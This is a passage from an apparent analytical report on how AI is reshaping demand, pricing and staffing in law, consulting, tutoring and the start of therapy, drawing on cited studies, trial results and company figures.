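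Demand has recovered in some areas where AI does well. Tax work picked up after a weak period, and litigation hours rose from slightly below their 2019 level in 2022 to 8% above it by 2025, and were still growing strongly in the third quarter of 2026. Intellectual property is the only area in which the tiers have visibly diverged. In the second quarter of 2026 it grew solidly at the Second Hundred, while at midsize firms it was the only practice area to contract. This is consistent with larger firms using AI to win work from smaller ones, but also with one group having landed a few big patent disputes.

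## Consulting

Consulting is harder to study than law. Most of the large firms are private partnerships that publish little beyond their revenue, and nobody publishes figures on fees and hours by tier like those Thomson Reuters collects for American law firms. The available evidence comes from a few listed companies, trade journalists and the firms' own announcements, which also serve as advertising.

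### Why profit depends on juniors

Partners sell projects, and juniors do most of the work. The firm bills clients for everyone's hours, pays the juniors much less than it charges for them, and divides the difference among the partners. A partner's profit therefore depends heavily on how many juniors the partner can keep busy:

$$\text{profit from juniors} = n\,(rh - c)$$

where $n$ is the number of juniors per partner, $r$ the hourly rate, $h$ the hours each junior bills in a year and $c$ what each one costs.

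Suppose a partner has nine juniors who each bill 1,500 hours at $200 and cost $180,000 in pay and overheads. The partner keeps $120,000 from each junior, or $1.08 million in total. AI then does a third of the juniors' work, so the partner needs only six of them. If clients pay by the hour, the partner keeps $720,000, a third less than before, and has to sell 50% more work to make up the loss. If clients keep paying the old price for each project, revenue stays at $2.7 million while the cost of the juniors falls to $1.08 million. The partner then keeps $1.62 million, 50% more than before.

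At the government rates quoted earlier, 1,500 hours of a junior analyst's time would bring McKinsey about $509,000 and Management Concepts about $110,000. Management Concepts has to cover salary, office and profit from that smaller sum. An elite firm therefore has more to lose on each junior whose work AI takes over, but a mid-tier firm has less money to spend on adapting.

### One project, step by step

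The most detailed breakdown of a project covers the work of economists on lawsuits, a specialised branch of consulting. *AI Is Coming for the Economic Consulting Industry* (Birjandi and Zadeh, 2026) uses reports from lawyers and analysts to estimate how much time AI saves on each task. Mona Birjandi works for a law firm and Mery Zadeh for a company that advises on AI risk.

When shareholders sue a company for hiding bad news, the consultants on the case need an event study, which measures how far the share price moved when the news came out, after allowing for the movement of the whole market. A junior consultant used to spend two to four days collecting prices, running the model and laying out the tables. A coding agent such as Claude Code can now do this in under an hour from a description in ordinary English. Firms also have a second economist redo each analysis from scratch before releasing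 it, which roughly doubles its cost. AI agents can do most of that checking too, with an economist reviewing what they find.

In the table, the hours before AI for research, checking, the opposing report and cross-examination are roughly the midpoints of Birjandi and Zadeh's ranges. The other hours before AI are invented. The hours after AI are based on the midpoint of each estimated saving.

| Step | Estimated saving | Hours before AI | Hours with AI |
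|---|---|---|---|
| Background research | 80–90% | 20 | 3 |
| Collecting and cleaning data | 70–85% | 24 | 5 |
| Building and running the model | 50–70% | 24 | 10 |
| Drafting the report and exhibits | 60–75% | 30 | 10 |
| Independent check | 85–95% | 15 | 1.5 |
| Criticising the other side's report | 50–65% | 12 | 5 |
| Preparing for cross-examination | 50–70% | 15 | 6 |
| Expert's meetings and testimony | None assumed | 20 | 20 |
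| Total | | 160 | about 60 |

The project's total hours fall by more than 60%, mostly because junior staff work fewer hours. The expert still works 20 hours, which rises from an eighth of the total to a third.

These savings may be too high for ordinary consulting. Duncan, Anderson and Saviano (2025) report in *AI Is Changing the Structure of Consulting Firms* that McKinsey's internal tool, Lilli, cut research and synthesis time by about 30%, far less than the 80–90% in the table. McKinsey's figure is older and covers a whole firm, while Birjandi and Zadeh describe what a current tool can do on a suitable task. The table's figure for checking is the most doubtful. Agents are good at finding errors in code, but consultants at Boston Consulting Group failed to notice that GPT-4 had led them to the wrong brand, and an economist who spends 90 minutes on a review that used to take two days may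 miss the same kind of mistake.

Early in a strategy project, juniors gather data, model scenarios and make slides. Boston Consulting Group's Deckster tool produces a slide deck in minutes. The later steps take more human time because the team has to interview managers, get rival departments to agree and then help carry out the plan.

### From hours to results

Clients who pay by the hour now have trouble knowing what they are buying. Birjandi and Zadeh point out that an invoice does not show which hours involved AI, so a firm could charge for ten hours when the work took two.

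Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, work out what should replace the hourly bill. (Brynjolfsson's laboratory at Stanford has received a gift from Accenture, which had no say over the paper.) A client cannot see how hard a consultant tries, and so pays according to something visible, either the inputs, such as hours, or the outcome. The better of the two is the one that says more about the consultant's effort. In their model,

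$$\frac{\text{weight on outcome}}{\text{weight on inputs}} = \frac{\text{noise in the cost signal}}{\text{noise in the outcome signal}}$$

where noise means variance. Suppose a retailer hires consultants to cut its warehouse costs, and the noise is 1 for hours and 4 for the change in costs. The ratio is then one to four, and a fifth of the performance-related pay should depend on results. If AI makes hours four times as noisy a guide to effort, the two weights become equal and the share rises to half. But both signals are now poor, so the retailer should also make less of the fee depend on performance and more of it a flat sum.

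An AI agent that consultants install in a client's warehouse makes results easier to measure because it records every delivery. But the client still can't tell from those records how much of the saving came from the consultants and how much from cheaper fuel. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos conclude that where this problem is serious, pricing will settle on a mix of fixed fee and bonus rather than move on to payment by results.

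Consulting firms are moving away from charging for time. McKinsey disclosed in November 2025 that about a quarter of its global fees came from outcome-based pricing, and PwC's US tax leader has said that time matters less and less in the firm's pricing discussions with clients. Clients are also asking for a share of the savings from AI. The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026) describes Accenture and the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) as the firms under pressure.

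The pressure is weaker where a lot is at stake. Birjandi and Zadeh say that companies in large lawsuits choose experts by their record in court, have few credible names to choose from, and hesitate to argue over fees with someone whose sworn testimony they will depend on. These constraints don't apply to buyers of routine market research, so elite specialists are more likely to keep the gains from AI than firms that sell standard work.

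Payment by results also suits large firms better than small ones. A firm with a thousand projects can afford to lose its bonus on some of them. A ten-person consultancy that stakes a third of its fee on one client's costs may be unable to pay its staff if that client's sales collapse.

### Results by tier in 2025 and 2026

The strategy firms (McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Bain) charge the most. The Big Four sell consulting alongside audit and tax, and implementers such as Accenture, IBM Consulting and Capgemini mainly install and run large computer systems. Below them are mid-size firms, many of which specialize, and then boutiques and independent consultants.

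| Tier | Revenue | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy houses | Boston Consulting Group: $14.4 billion in 2025, up by a single-digit percentage | McKinsey: reportedly cutting about a tenth of its staff |
| Big Four | UK: up about 2% in the last financial year, with general consulting down | UK graduate intakes down 13% at PwC, 18% at Deloitte and 29% at KPMG |
| Implementers | Accenture: $74.2 billion in fiscal 2026, up about 6%. IBM Consulting: $21.2 billion in 2025, up 1.8% | Accenture: still hiring, but more slowly |
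| Mid-size | Charles River Associates: up about 10% in fiscal 2024 | 5.8% fewer consultants |
| Boutiques and independents | No comparable figures | Small, mostly senior teams |

The strategy firms' growth is modest. *Why consulting giants aren't quaking at Anthropic’s new AI venture* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that Boston Consulting Group credited AI work for its growth. The newsletter essay *Why AI just made consulting more expensive* describes McKinsey as keeping its revenue flat with a tenth fewer people, and attributes this to the firm dropping low-priced tasks and charging full price for judgement. The same numbers would also fit a firm that had overhired and then cut staff.

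At the Big Four, consulting has grown more slowly than tax. StrategyU's *The strategy consulting industry in 2026* compares their service lines worldwide. Deloitte's technology consulting grew 2.5% and its tax and legal work 5.8%. KPMG's advisory arm grew 2.9% in fiscal 2025, against 7.5% for tax and legal. EY's consulting grew 4.4% and its tax work 6.0%, but EY-Parthenon, its strategy and transactions arm, grew 7.4% to $6.8 billion. Companies have to file tax returns every year but can postpone consulting projects, so the gap between tax and consulting could open in any weak economy. EY-Parthenon's faster growth suggests that strategy and deals held up better than systems work.

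Accenture is the main exception among firms that sell a lot of standard work. It was still growing in its final quarter, when revenue rose 6% and new bookings 4%, and its shares jumped more than 17% on the day of the results, according to Fairfield (2026), in *Accenture CEO*. A jump that large reflects investors' earlier pessimism more than Accenture's place in the market. IBM Consulting grew 4% in the first quarter of 2026, and its head claimed an 18-month lead over competitors, according to Ward-Brennan (2026), in *IBM's consulting chief warns AI will 'implode' unprepared rivals*.

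Firms have cut junior recruitment more clearly than anything else. TechFinitive's *AI hits jobs for consultants, graduates* gives the British intakes in the table, including PwC's 1,300 entry-level places, 200 fewer than before. People Matters' *Big Four cut entry-level jobs amid AI and cost pressures* reports that the four firms' graduate job adverts fell 44% in 2025. Adverts fell more than intakes, perhaps because one advert can cover many places. PwC mainly blamed a slow economy but also mentioned AI. Its US chief executive said in August 2026 that the firm was hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists (Stan, 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*).

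Traders Union's *Consulting firms keep entry-level hiring steady as AI reshapes pay and recruiting* finds that the kinds of people firms want have changed more than starting pay has, and lists base salaries of $100,000 at EY and $105,000 at Accenture. MY-CPE's *How AI is quietly rewriting the consulting model* reports that the top consultancies have frozen starting salaries for a third year. At 3% inflation, three years without a raise would cut real pay by about 8%, so an unchanged salary can still reflect weak demand for graduates. Both sources are thin, and neither separates mid-tier firms from the rest.

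### AI companies as consultants

AI model developers have started to sell consulting. In May 2026, OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company with $4 billion to install AI inside large businesses. Its first acquisition was Tomoro, a 150-person consultancy. StrategyU reports that McKinsey, Bain and Capgemini invested in the new company. In October 2026, Anthropic was reported to be planning a European consultancy with Hg, a London private equity firm. KPMG has a partnership with Anthropic, which *Big Four consulting has 2 AI nightmares* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents as KPMG's answer to the threat.

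These ventures don't fit well with the idea that AI will replace consultants. If large companies could deploy agents just by following the manual, OpenAI would not need to acquire 150 deployment specialists. The AI companies seem to have found that businesses need help reorganising their work around the tools, and that this help is worth selling. Here they compete with Accenture, the Big Four and smaller technology consultancies, and much less with partners who advise chief executives on mergers.

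A mid-size technology consultancy is in the weakest position of these. It has no model of its own, has no stake in the new ventures and is less well known, though it may win clients that are too small to interest OpenAI's deployment teams.

### Who is losing?

Birjandi and Zadeh expect the industry to have "a hollowed-out middle", by which they mean the middle ranks of each firm. Economists with five to ten years' experience cost too much to manage AI full-time and are not yet well enough known to testify. A firm that drops them may keep all its clients, in which case the middle of the market would not hollow out.

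Birjandi and Zadeh's main evidence is Charles River Associates, a publicly traded economic consultancy. Its consultant numbers fell 5.8% in fiscal 2024 while revenue per consultant rose from about $621,000 to $727,000, which implies that total revenue grew by about 10%. Birjandi and Zadeh interpret this as AI replacing workers, but 2024 was early for that, before agents could run an event study unaided. A firm with underused staff could produce the same figures by cutting some of them and keeping the rest busier. The company is also a poor example of a mid-tier firm, since Birjandi and Zadeh put rates in antitrust cases at $500 to $900 an hour, which overlaps with what McKinsey charges the government for a manager.

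A rival account holds that the largest firms suffer most because they sold the most standard work. In City AM's *Cuts, struggles and breakups*, the recruiter James O'Dowd says that the big consultancies are built to grow by billing for people's time, which makes smaller graduate intakes a real challenge for them. The slow growth of the Big Four's consulting arms fits this account, as does KPMG's remark to CNBC in November 2026 that some kinds of paid advice no longer exist. KPMG sells AI work and gains by describing the old work as finished, but firms seldom advertise losing a product, so the remark deserves a little more weight than most.

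Accenture's growth and the timing of the Big Four's troubles both count against this account. *The Big Four must wake up from their pandemic dream* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) traces those troubles to the pandemic, when a rush of work led the firms to hire heavily. Demand then slowed, few people left because other jobs were scarce, and the firms began making cuts, most recently KPMG's plan to cut 200 advisory jobs. All of this could have happened without AI. British revenue growth of 2% is probably below inflation, but so is growth in many industries in a stagnant economy.

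In the last account, small firms gain because AI does the work of the juniors they could never afford. In the lawsuit example, an independent economist who once needed a team for 160 hours could finish alone in about eight working days. Duncan and colleagues describe several firms built this way. Monevate advises on pricing without a layer of analysts. SIB uses AI agents to search clients' invoices for savings and calls in human experts only where needed. Unity Advisory, which former Big Four partners founded with $300 million of private money, employs small teams of senior people.

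Duncan and colleagues give no revenue for any of these firms, and two of the three authors run a similar firm, Disruptive Edge. A firm with $300 million behind it is hardly small. The account also depends on clients taking a chance on an unfamiliar firm, which is difficult when they cannot judge the advice. Former Big Four partners already have a reputation, but a competent consultant from a regional firm has the same tools and less to show a new client.

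Official statistics do not settle whether AI is hollowing out mid-tier consulting. The US Census Bureau counts consulting firms and their employees by size every year, but it publishes receipts by firm size only every fifth year, and the latest are for 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. It also sorts firms by number of employees, so a firm of ten former McKinsey partners falls in the same category as a firm of ten generalists who help local manufacturers. For now, the available figures show slow growth at most large firms and less junior hiring at several of them, but not where mid-tier clients are going.

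New work could also make up for the hours that firms lose. Birjandi and Zadeh describe economists who use AI to screen thousands of company pension plans for excessive fees and rank them by likely damages before any lawyer has taken the case. Economists will also be needed for lawsuits over prices set by software and to audit companies' AI systems for bias. Specialists will get most of this work, and Birjandi and Zadeh do not know whether it will be enough to replace the lost hours.

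### Will clients do the work themselves?

Clients can now use AI instead of hiring consultants. The essay *Consultant heal thyself* argues that a company that can produce a reasonable market overview or a first version of a strategy in minutes will struggle to justify paying a team for weeks to produce something similar. JPMorgan Chase has already replaced some outside advisers with its own AI tools, according to Birjandi and Zadeh, and The Logic's *Top consulting firms are being hit by an AI reckoning* reports that major clients are pulling back and becoming more self-sufficient. INSEAD Knowledge's *McKinsey in a Box* says that cheap AI analysis is also available to the 99% of the world's businesses that traditional firms priced out.

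The quality of the advice managers get from chatbots is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reports research on hidden biases in this advice, and a manager who lacks the knowledge to write a strategy may also be unable to spot those biases.

Luis Garicano's models of knowledge hierarchies predict heavy losses for people who do clean, easily checked tasks, but he does not expect organisations to run on AI advice alone. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of his July 2026 talk, gives three reasons why AI cannot hold authority: people keep private information from anyone they do not trust, somebody has to be liable when things go wrong, and people who cannot assess a decision judge it by how it was made.

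A manufacturer that has to close one of its two factories can use a chatbot to compare their costs in an hour. But the chatbot will not learn that the cheaper factory depends on one engineer who is about to retire if the manager there does not mention it. If the closure breaks a contract, the company cannot recover its losses from the chatbot. The workers who lose their jobs are also more likely to accept the decision if outside consultants have visited, listened and published their reasons.

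The journalist Robert Armstrong also thinks that the valuable part of consulting comes after the analysis. In *Who needs consultants in the age of AI?* (2026), he calls getting a company to carry out changes a "contact sport" for humans only. The technology analyst Benedict Evans has suggested that companies pay consultants to handle their internal politics. The economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue in *The Big Con* that consultants mostly create an impression of value. If these less flattering accounts are right, cheap analysis threatens the big firms less than it seems to, because analysis was not what they were selling.

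A chief executive whose plan fails can tell the board that McKinsey recommended it, but a regional consultancy's name gives much less cover. Implementation is more promising for mid-tier firms, especially those that already know the client's managers and premises. But many of them sell reports, and would have to learn implementation while competing with Accenture and the AI companies for the work.

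The value of having someone to blame depends on what the client can recover. In 2025 Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's employment department on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department paid about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published version cited works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing that it had used a generative AI model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, the Associated Press reported in October 2025. The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed.

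Deloitte lost part of its fee and some of its reputation. The department bore the rest of the cost, and an academic whom nobody had hired did the checking. *A report on the benefits of AI* (Moon, 2026) describes an investigation that reported that KPMG's paper on the benefits of AI was also full of AI-generated errors. Still, the department could ask Deloitte for a refund, which it could not have done if it had put its questions straight to a chatbot.

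## Tutoring

Tutoring is easier to evaluate than consulting because pupils sit exams. Researchers usually report gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. Across 96 randomised trials, tutoring raised achievement by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, according to a handbook chapter from the AEFP, an American association for research on education finance and policy. That gain would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 61st.

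Tutoring has smaller effects in larger programmes. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) pooled 282 trials and found that those most like a large public programme had effects a third to a half as big as the average. A third to a half of 0.29 would be 0.10 to 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move the middle pupil to the 54th or 56th percentile. One large American programme after the pandemic did not raise course grades in either of its subjects, and Kraft told The Hechinger Report that researchers needed to "recalibrate" their expectations. An AI tutor therefore needs a smaller effect to match human tutors in a big school programme than in a small trial with carefully chosen tutors.

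*Improving Student Learning with Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring* (2023) cites a 2021 estimate that private one-to-one tutoring in the United States costs $2,500 or more per pupil. Some families pay this themselves, often for children who are already doing well. Schools also pay for tutoring, mainly for pupils who have fallen behind, and American schools expanded it greatly after the pandemic. In South Korea, where three-quarters of pupils take private tuition, it is an ordinary household expense.

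### Finished homework and learning

Pupils can use a chatbot to finish homework without learning anything. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand pupils in Turkish high schools. One group practised maths without AI. A second could ask GPT-4 anything, including for the answer. A third had a version that used guidance from teachers to give hints without giving the answer.

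KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils with the open chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without AI, and pupils with the hint version solved 127% more. On a later test without help, the open-chatbot group scored 17% worse than the pupils who had practiced without AI, and the hint group scored about the same as them.

A parent who saw only the homework would have thought both tools were excellent. Exam results eventually give the parent a better measure, but the family may have cancelled the tutor by then. Clients rarely get a similar check on a consultant's advice. A stronger model than GPT-4 would not necessarily help, because more reliable answers are also more tempting to copy.

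The same thing seems to happen outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It compared maths problems that a chatbot can easily solve with ones it cannot, and supervised work with unsupervised work. Generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the result depends on the comparison being fair, but it agrees with the Turkish experiment.

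How a student uses the tool also matters. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, some with AI and some without, and then were all tested without AI. Those who had used AI scored higher on the first test and still had a smaller lead a week later. The lead lasted among students who had used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had let it write for them.

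Two trials of purpose-built or supervised AI tutoring produced clear gains. Kestin and colleagues ran a crossover trial in a Harvard physics course, in which the same students used an AI tutor and attended active-learning classes. Students learned more from the AI tutor, judging by tests taken immediately afterwards. The tutor followed a structured lesson that the researchers had prepared. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that the experiment was too short to show whether the students remembered the material later. The experiment also compared the AI with a class, which is cheaper and less personal than a private tutor.

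*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study, evaluated a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary pupils practised English with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. The programme raised English scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and scores on a wider test that included digital skills by 0.31. The researchers estimated that the gain was equivalent to 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. Pupils in the programme also got extra English sessions that the others did not, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to the chatbot. A human tutor might have done as well, but many of these families could not have paid for one. Girls and pupils with higher initial marks gained most.

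### Getting pupils to use an AI tutor

Trials in ordinary classrooms have been less encouraging. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year experiment in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The researchers randomly chose some pupils to spend their existing daily remedial maths sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, set to coach them without giving answers. Their maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the same as earlier gains from Khan Academy without the AI.

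Nearly all pupils (96%) tried Khanmigo, but few kept using it. The median pupil sent it a message on only a third of practice days and in 17% of exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the main obstacle is getting pupils to engage at all.

University students can do worse with an AI tutor than without one. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues report a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large American public university. Comparing sections of the same course, they found that access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile. Activity on the course website fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The most likely explanation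 is that students let the tutor replace work they would otherwise have done. With only 30 instructors, a few unusual classes could have a large influence, and the estimated drop in grades across all courses (0.29 standard deviations) is less certain. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, compares this trial with another study by the same researcher, which found tentative evidence that a little AI maths practice might help struggling middle-school pupils.

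A bigger trial points the other way. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), researchers encouraged instructors to build AI tools they thought would suit their students. Over three semesters and 7,200 students, those tools improved results in supervised, in-person exams. Experienced private tutors, like experienced instructors, know where students get stuck, so they could also sell AI practice they design for pupils to do between lessons.

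The research is growing quickly from a small base. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 papers that can establish cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Only five of the new studies of tools for pupils took place in American schools.

### Human tutors with AI

Tutor CoPilot gives suggestions to the tutor, and the pupil never sees the tool. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested it in spring 2024 with 783 tutors who taught maths by text chat to children from low-income areas of the southern United States. When a pupil made a mistake, a tutor with the tool could press a button to see three suggested replies, then edit or ignore them.

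Pupils passed the short quiz at the end of 66% of sessions when their tutor had the tool, against 62% when the tutor did not. For low-rated tutors, the pass rate rose from 56% to 65% with the tool, which brought them level with better-rated tutors who did not have it. Tutors with the tool asked pupils to explain their reasoning more often and gave less generic praise.

Wang and colleagues estimate that the pass rate rose by 14 points in sessions where tutors used the tool. Compared with the average gain, this implies that tutors used it in only about three sessions out of ten. The researchers calculate that a full year with the tool would raise standardised test scores by only about 0.024 standard deviations, roughly a twelfth of the average effect of tutoring. Pupils' ratings of the tutors and the sessions did not change, so a weak tutor who improved in this way would have had no better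 reviews to show parents and no obvious way to charge more.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British trial that Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a maths platform, ran on their own products. It involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform gave either a pre-written hint or a chat session. The chat was either with one of 17 qualified teachers or with the LearnLM AI, with one of those teachers approving every message before the pupil saw it.

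| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | AI with a human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the second attempt at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct at some point before the end of the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Correct on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Pupils helped by a human tutor did nearly 26 points better than those given a hint on the question they were working on, and 4.5 points better on the next topic. Most of the immediate benefit of tutoring was therefore limited to that one question. On the next topic, pupils helped by the supervised AI did 5.5 points better than those helped by a human alone, though the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The trial lasted seven weeks, and pupils moved between human and AI sessions, so it cannot show which would have helped more over a year.

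The teachers approved 74% of LearnLM's messages unchanged and found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. They most often stepped in because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after a pupil had understood or run out of patience. About a fifth of the edits changed the tone, for example to greet a pupil whom the tutor had already helped twice. The trial did not test LearnLM unsupervised, so we can't tell from it how many pupils would have given up without those edits.

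### The cost per pupil

Most of the teachers said LearnLM was most useful for letting them help several pupils at once. The trial did not measure how many, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose a tutor needs 60 seconds to write a message, 10 seconds to approve a draft and 45 seconds to fix one. If 74% of drafts need no change, the average message takes about 19 seconds, and a tutor can handle about three conversations in the time one used to take.

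The table uses the $2,500 estimate for a year of one-to-one tutoring and $96 for a year of the cheapest paid version of ChatGPT. Tutor CoPilot costs about $20 a year per tutor, or $1 a pupil for a tutor with 20 pupils.

| Arrangement | Tutor | Software | Total per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool alone | – | $96 | $96 |
| AI tool, one tutor supervising five pupils | $500 | $96 | $596 |
| AI tool, one tutor supervising three pupils | $833 | $96 | $929 |
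| One-to-one tutor | $2,500 | – | $2,500 |
| One-to-one tutor with a co-pilot | $2,500 | $1 | $2,501 |

These figures slightly understate the cost of the supervised versions, because some of the $2,500 pays for recruiting tutors and arranging lessons, which would not fall in proportion. A tutor teaching three pupils together without AI would also cost $833 per pupil, so the AI has to make those sessions noticeably better than ordinary small-group tutoring.

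Software compares well with one-to-one tutoring on cost. If $96 buys the 0.07 gain of the Tennessee pupils, each tenth of a standard deviation costs about $140. The same gain from one-to-one tutoring costs between $1,700 and $2,500, at the large-programme effect of 0.10 to 0.15. However, practice without AI produced about the same gain in Tennessee, and school staff were presumably in the room. A family also cannot buy five subscriptions and get five times the learning. A parent whose child is a year behind may reasonably pay for tutoring because the cheaper service cannot produce a large enough gain.

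Supervised tutoring would keep human tutors in the market, but perhaps fewer of them. With three pupils per tutor, the price falls by 63%, and the number of paying pupils has to triple to keep tutors' total hours the same. With five, the price falls by 76% and the number of pupils has to grow fivefold. Some of that growth is plausible, since most families cannot afford $2,500, but many of them cannot afford $929 either.

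### Who has lost customers

Chegg, which sells homework help by subscription, has lost more than any other company in this market that publishes its accounts. Its academic revenue fell from $60.2 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $30.0 million a year later, according to EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026). The company blames falling website traffic and competition from free and paid AI. Its workplace skills business shrank by only 6%.

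Chegg was already a cheap service, so its decline is mostly one cheap tier replacing another, but it shows how quickly customers leave when they only want a particular problem explained. Duolingo, a language-learning app, also competes with chatbots but sells a daily habit of practice. Over the same year, its quarterly revenue grew by 13.7% to $309 million and its daily users by 29% to 64.9 million (24/7 Wall St., *Duolingo Q3 2026*, 2026). Software can evidently motivate some people, but Duolingo's users choose to use it, unlike most children in remedial maths sessions.

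Nerdy, which owns Varsity Tutors and connects families with human tutors online, is closer to the middle tier. Wallace (2026) reported in *Nerdy Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* that the company announced in August 2026 that it would wind down its business supplying tutors to schools and leave First Tutors, a small British operation. Its losses were narrowing at the time. Third-quarter revenue was $33.2 million, according to Edgeman (2026) in *Nerdy (NYSE:NRDY) Issues Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.68 EPS*, and the company was still losing about 17 cents on each dollar of sales. School districts' extra pandemic money has run out, which could explain the retreat from schools even if AI played no part.

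South Korea has better data on families because the government surveys their spending on private tuition every year. Total spending fell in 2025 while spending per participating pupil rose 2%, which implies that the number of pupils taking tuition fell by about 7.5%. Part of that drop is because Korea has fewer schoolchildren every year. The rest could be a selection effect, with price-sensitive families leaving, but a 2% rise is too close to ordinary inflation to show that tutors gained any pricing power.

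Schools are buying AI tutors faster than the evidence can show what works, according to *Research on AI Tutoring* from the National Student Support Accelerator, a Stanford centre that studies tutoring. LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (2026) reports that some American states are spending millions of dollars on tools such as Amira, which listens to children read and responds to their mistakes. Susanna Loeb, who runs the Stanford centre, told the publication that the biggest finding so far was that "the take-up is very low". Las Cruces, a New Mexico district where parents had objected to the storage of children's voice recordings, has decided to stop using Amira for tutoring.

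Most of these purchases seem to add to human teaching. The Tennessee schools put Khanmigo into sessions that already existed, and New Mexico uses Amira to test young children's reading as well as to tutor them. England's education department has an AI tutoring pilot. Third Space Learning, which sells an AI maths tutor there, presents it in *All Your AI Tutoring Questions Answered* as help for pupils whom schools could not otherwise afford to tutor. The company has a product to sell, but it is probably right that many of these pupils had no tutor for the AI to replace. Human tutoring programmes will be at greater risk when a school has to cut its budget and can keep only the human tutors or the AI.

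### Explaining, turning up and reassuring parents

Tutors who mainly explain how to solve problems are exposed to competition from AI. Several teachers in the Eedi trial said that LearnLM explained things or asked questions in ways they had not thought of. Older pupils who are keen to learn can get explanations from a chatbot at any hour for a few dollars a month, and they are likely to be the first to leave their tutors. The Nigerian results support this, since pupils who were already doing well gained most from the AI.

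The tutors who lose these pupils keep the reluctant ones, who are harder to teach. A child who will not open a maths book is unlikely to ask Khanmigo about maths. Wendy Graham, a teacher and parent in Las Cruces, told LA School Report that when she offered Amira to her son, he looked at the screen as if to say "This isn't happening". A tutor who arrives every Tuesday at five solves that problem by being there, at least for an hour.

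Some of this advantage may come from how today's tools work. Pupils had to ask Khanmigo for help, whereas the Eedi platform started a conversation whenever a pupil got something wrong. A tool that detects when a child stops working and messages the parent could also supply some of the discipline. The remaining difference would be that a child may not mind disappointing software.

Parents also pay tutors to judge how their child is doing. The Turkish experiment gives them a good reason to want this, because homework marks become a poor guide once a pupil can use a chatbot. An ordinary tutor can make that judgement by watching the child solve a problem unaided, perhaps in a monthly session while AI handles the practice in between. Many families would then keep a human tutor but buy fewer hours.

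For tutoring to hollow out, the expensive tier would also have to gain share. The Korean spending figures cannot show whether it has, because they do not separate families who hire elite private tutors from those who hire ordinary ones. Tutor CoPilot helped the lowest-rated tutors most, which gives schools less reason to pay extra for the best.

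## Therapy and coaching

Therapists and coaches sell conversation, and clients mostly decide for themselves whether it helped, whereas parents can eventually check a tutor's work against exam results. The two services look alike, but the law and the payment system treat them very differently. In the United States, a therapist needs a state licence, which normally requires a postgraduate degree, supervised practice and an exam. Anyone can work as a coach, and the credentials issued by the International Coaching Federation are optional.

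### Two ways to price an hour

American therapists who take no insurance commonly charge between $100 and $200 a session. Those who take insurance accept a fee set by the insurer, and the patient pays only part of it. If the fee is $110 and the patient's share is $25, four sessions a month cost the patient $100 and the insurer $340. A coaching client, or the client's employer, pays the whole fee.

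Insurance can change how a chatbot competes. In the earlier pricing example, an AI tool of quality 0.30 at a price of 0.03 took three-quarters of the clients of a mid-tier adviser who offered quality 0.6 for 0.24. If an insurer pays three-quarters of the adviser's fee, the client's price falls to 0.06. A client of type $t$ prefers the human if

$$0.6t - 0.06 > 0.3t - 0.03$$

which is true whenever $t$ is above 0.1. Below 0.1, the tool is not worth its price either. So the tool attracts nobody, as long as everyone who wants a human can get one.

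Coaches can raise their fees when price-sensitive clients leave, but therapists who depend on insurers cannot, so among therapists a selection effect can appear only in those who charge patients directly.

### Queues and empty hours

Many people cannot get a therapist. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office about a bill he wrote. In the American Psychological Association's 2023 survey, 56% of psychologists had no room for new patients.

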